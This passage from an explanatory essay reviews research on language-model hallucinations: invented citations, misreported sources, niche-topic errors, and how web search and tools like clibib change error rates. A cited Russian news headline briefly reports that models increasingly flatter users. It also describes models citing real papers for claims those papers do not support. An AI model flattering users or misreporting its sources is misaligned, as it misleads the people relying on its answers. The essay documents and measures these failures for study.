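A model could also have a high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience while rarely misleading anyone. If it answered 95 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the other five, its rate would be 100%. A low rate is good evidence that a model can decline to answer a short question when it doesn't know the answer, but weak evidence that it can write a page about a little-known topic without adding unsupported details.

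### The newest models rarely invent references

In November 2026, several news reports described a Stanford finding that the newest models had almost stopped making up references. The finding comes from Queen and Zou's *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), which retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026.

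In 2023, Walters and Wilder checked the references in short literature reviews by ChatGPT and found that 55% were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented citations, although some still did. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study, Turner (2026) describes the rate of invented citations for the best current models as at or near zero.

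Queen and Zou call a finding "expired" when the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. For invented citations, the original figure was 55%, so the finding could count as expired with a rate as high as 11%. The newest models do better than that.

This rerun used Walters and Wilder's prompts, which let the model choose its references, so it did not focus on obscure papers. Models given that choice tend to cite well-known work. In Naser's audit, for example, the real papers that models cited typically had hundreds of citations. A model could therefore write a literature review with no fake references and still give the wrong authors when asked about a particular paper with six citations.

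The rerun also checks whether the cited works exist, which is a weaker test than HalluHard's because a real paper passes even if the model misreports the paper's findings.

Another of the 50 findings, "niche-domain hallucinations", is closer to the HalluHard question. Queen and Zou list it among the 17 that have weakened but not expired, meaning that more than a fifth of the original effect remains. The same group includes invented package names, the weakness that Dasu and colleagues found in JavaScript requests. It also includes the "reversal curse", models' difficulty with questions that reverse the order in which they learned a fact. Supporters of the recall explanation would expect this difficulty to matter for niche items.

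So the study provides evidence that hallucinations about niche subjects have become less common, but have declined more slowly than fake references. It does not repeat HalluHard's comparison of niche and invented items. The 50 findings come from papers written between late 2022 and late 2025, according to a Russian news report on the study (Gubailovsky, 2026, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*), and HalluHard appeared in February 2026.

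HalluHard's finding could also be going out of date. Gubailovsky reports that the findings that expired lasted about 16 months on average. Repeating the 350 short questions on the newest models would be inexpensive.

Fake references remain a practical problem despite the progress. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had recorded 1,598 US court cases involving AI-invented citations, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. This rise is consistent with the Stanford result because the total can only grow, more lawyers use AI each year, and a filing that reaches a judge in 2026 may have come from an older or cheaper model.

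### What search fixes and what it leaves

Search comes close to solving the problem for short questions about well-documented facts. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with thinking and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. An estimated 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, so scores can hardly improve further. Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard partly because search had made such tests too easy.

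On HalluHard's research questions, web search made references that don't exist or have wrong details much less common. The reference failure rate fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 with thinking. The content failure rate also fell, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5 but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

A claim can fail both checks, so these rates overlap. Subtracting the reference failure rate from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims where the reference was correct but the source did not support the claim.

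| Research questions | Reference failed | Reference correct, claim unsupported | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking, search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Web search hardly changed the share of GPT-5.2's claims that had a correct reference but unsupported content. This understates the benefit of search, because the model gave many more correct references with search and so had more opportunities to misreport a real source. Among claims with a correct reference, the share with unsupported content fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5.

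These errors are harder for a reader to catch than fake references. Anyone who looks up an invented paper will find nothing, but a reader who finds a real paper with the right title and authors may not read far enough to notice that it doesn't support the claim.

Fan and colleagues think PDFs are part of the explanation. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links their search tools returned. A search result or an abstract page usually contains enough information for a correct reference, but it often leaves out the sample size, the method or the limitations, so a model that describes those must rely on memory or guess. HalluHard's judge can download and read PDFs, so it can detect mistakes that the model had no way to check.

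The same obstacle may explain why Opus 4.5 did better. Claude cited many more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often retrieved research papers, and Fan and colleagues suggest that this accounts for the difference in content failures. Encyclopedia articles are ordinary web pages that a model can read in full. If Fan and colleagues are right, Opus 4.5 did better partly because it chose sources it could open, so the result is weaker evidence of how accurately either model reports what it reads.

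That approach would work less well for obscure subjects. An encyclopedia can explain survival analysis, but it is unlikely to describe a paper with six citations, so a model would need the paper itself. Results with web search might be worse for the obscure half of the research questions than for the famous half, but the published rates combine both halves.

Search also helped much more in some subjects than in others:

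| Hallucination rate without → with search | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 → 33.0 | 84.0 → 29.6 | 85.6 → 29.2 | 25.7 → 29.0 | 60.0 → 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5 → 35.6 | 75.3 → 52.6 | 74.0 → 48.8 | 32.2 → 15.8 | 53.8 → 38.2 |

With web search, the hallucination rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 in law and for Opus 4.5 in coding. Both increases are within the margin of error, which is about 3 points for the legal claims and 5 for the coding responses even if all of them are independent, so search had no clear benefit in those two cases. Search halved GPT-5.2's rate in coding, so a model's search tool and how the model uses it seem to matter as much as the subject.

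These comparisons include only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The judge could not open the links from Google's search service, and the open models had no built-in search in the versions Fan and colleagues used. The results therefore don't show how well search works for Gemini, DeepSeek or GLM.

### Looking up a paper that the user names

Search should make HalluHard's short questions about papers much easier, because a model can look for the exact title and copy the answer from the publisher's page. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a very similar task in an April 2026 study. For each of 931 papers, three models with search wrote an entry in BibTeX, a standard format for references.

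The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every detail. If errors had been spread at random, with about eight details per entry, only about 23% of entries would have been fully correct. The mistakes therefore cluster in certain entries. Rao and Callison-Burch found that sometimes the authors, title and journal were all wrong, as if the model had given the reference for another paper. In other cases, only one detail was wrong, such as a number.

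Unlike HalluHard's search results, the study separates popular papers from little-cited ones. The popular papers are highly cited and date from 2010 to 2022. The little-cited papers date from 2015 to 2025 and are in the bottom quarter by citations for their journal or conference, typically with 0 to 7 citations. Papers from 2025 and 2026 form a third group, which mostly separates newness from obscurity.

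The 27.7-point drop in accuracy was between popular and recent papers, but the overall accuracy of 83.6% gives a rough idea of how the models did on little-cited ones. The dataset has 393 popular papers, 347 little-cited ones and 191 recent ones. If each paper contributed a similar number of details, the overall figure must be close to the average of the three groups' accuracies, weighted by size.

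If the models got 95% of the details right for popular papers, they would have got about 67% right for recent papers and would need about 80% for little-cited papers to produce the overall figure. If they got 92% right for popular papers, the figure for little-cited papers would be about 85%. The models must therefore have done better on little-cited papers than on recent ones, unless they were almost perfect on popular papers.

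This is only an estimate, but it suggests that search makes up for obscurity better than for newness, which would make sense if search tools take time to index new papers.

It also complicates a conclusion in the HalluHard paper. Fan and colleagues argue that unsupported details should become less common as models get better at retrieving and reading sources, while errors about niche facts are "intrinsically difficult" because new niche facts keep appearing. This reasoning applies more to new facts than to old, obscure ones such as the plasma donor paper's DOI, which will not change.

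Rao and Callison-Burch also tested a way to avoid relying on the model's memory. Their program, clibib, uses a paper's DOI or other identifier to fetch the stored record of its details. In the better of two versions, the model wrote an entry using search, then revised it in a separate step using that record. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the share of correct details reached 91.5%. Only 0.8% of details changed from right to wrong, compared with 4.8% when the model searched and revised in one step.

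These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers also used clibib to collect many of the correct references they marked the entries against. If a stored record contained a mistake, the model could copy it and still receive credit. The researchers reduced this risk by comparing the records with other databases.

Even with the stored record available, more than a fifth of the entries contained an error. A model can fail to find the right page, or find it and copy it inaccurately.

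### Do results without search still matter?

In July 2026, the AI researcher Florian Brand argued in a public exchange about HalluHard that only results with search matter. Maksym Andriushchenko, one of the benchmark's creators, replied that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can't practically search for every statement they make.

There is a strong case for Brand's position. Someone who needs a reference can use a model with search, and Rao and Callison-Burch criticise earlier citation studies for testing models without it, since researchers use search in practice. Figures from tests without search can mislead such users. In HalluHard, 84% of Opus 4.5's claims on research questions failed without search, but about 70% passed with it.

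Search costs alone are a fairly weak argument against having an agent check its statements. When Fan and colleagues tested their judge on ten responses with about 120 claims, the web searches cost around $0.11. At that price, the searches for 10,000 statements would cost about $9. But a model also has to read the results and decide whether they support each statement, which takes time and costs extra. An agent that did this at every step could become too slow to be useful.

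An agent also relies on much that it never states in a form it could check. For example, when a programming agent picks a software library, it may just write the library's name into the code. HalluHard's coding questions test this kind of knowledge, and Opus 4.5 did no better on them with web search.

If an agent can't search every time, it has to decide when to search, which raises the same problem as deciding when to decline. An agent that searched only when a subject seemed unfamiliar would look up an invented paper, find nothing and tell the user so. It would answer correctly from memory about a famous paper. But if a niche paper seemed familiar enough, the agent would skip the search and might get its authors wrong. It would then be using search for the questions that models already tend to decline, but not for the ones they tend to get wrong.

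Researchers could use HalluHard's short questions to test whether agents behave this way. They would let models choose whether to search, record how often the models searched for famous, niche and invented titles, and compare the answers with and without a search. If models searched less often for niche papers than for invented ones and made most of their errors when they didn't search, false familiarity would still be causing errors in models with full web access. If they searched for nearly all niche papers and copied the details correctly, Brand would be right about this kind of question.
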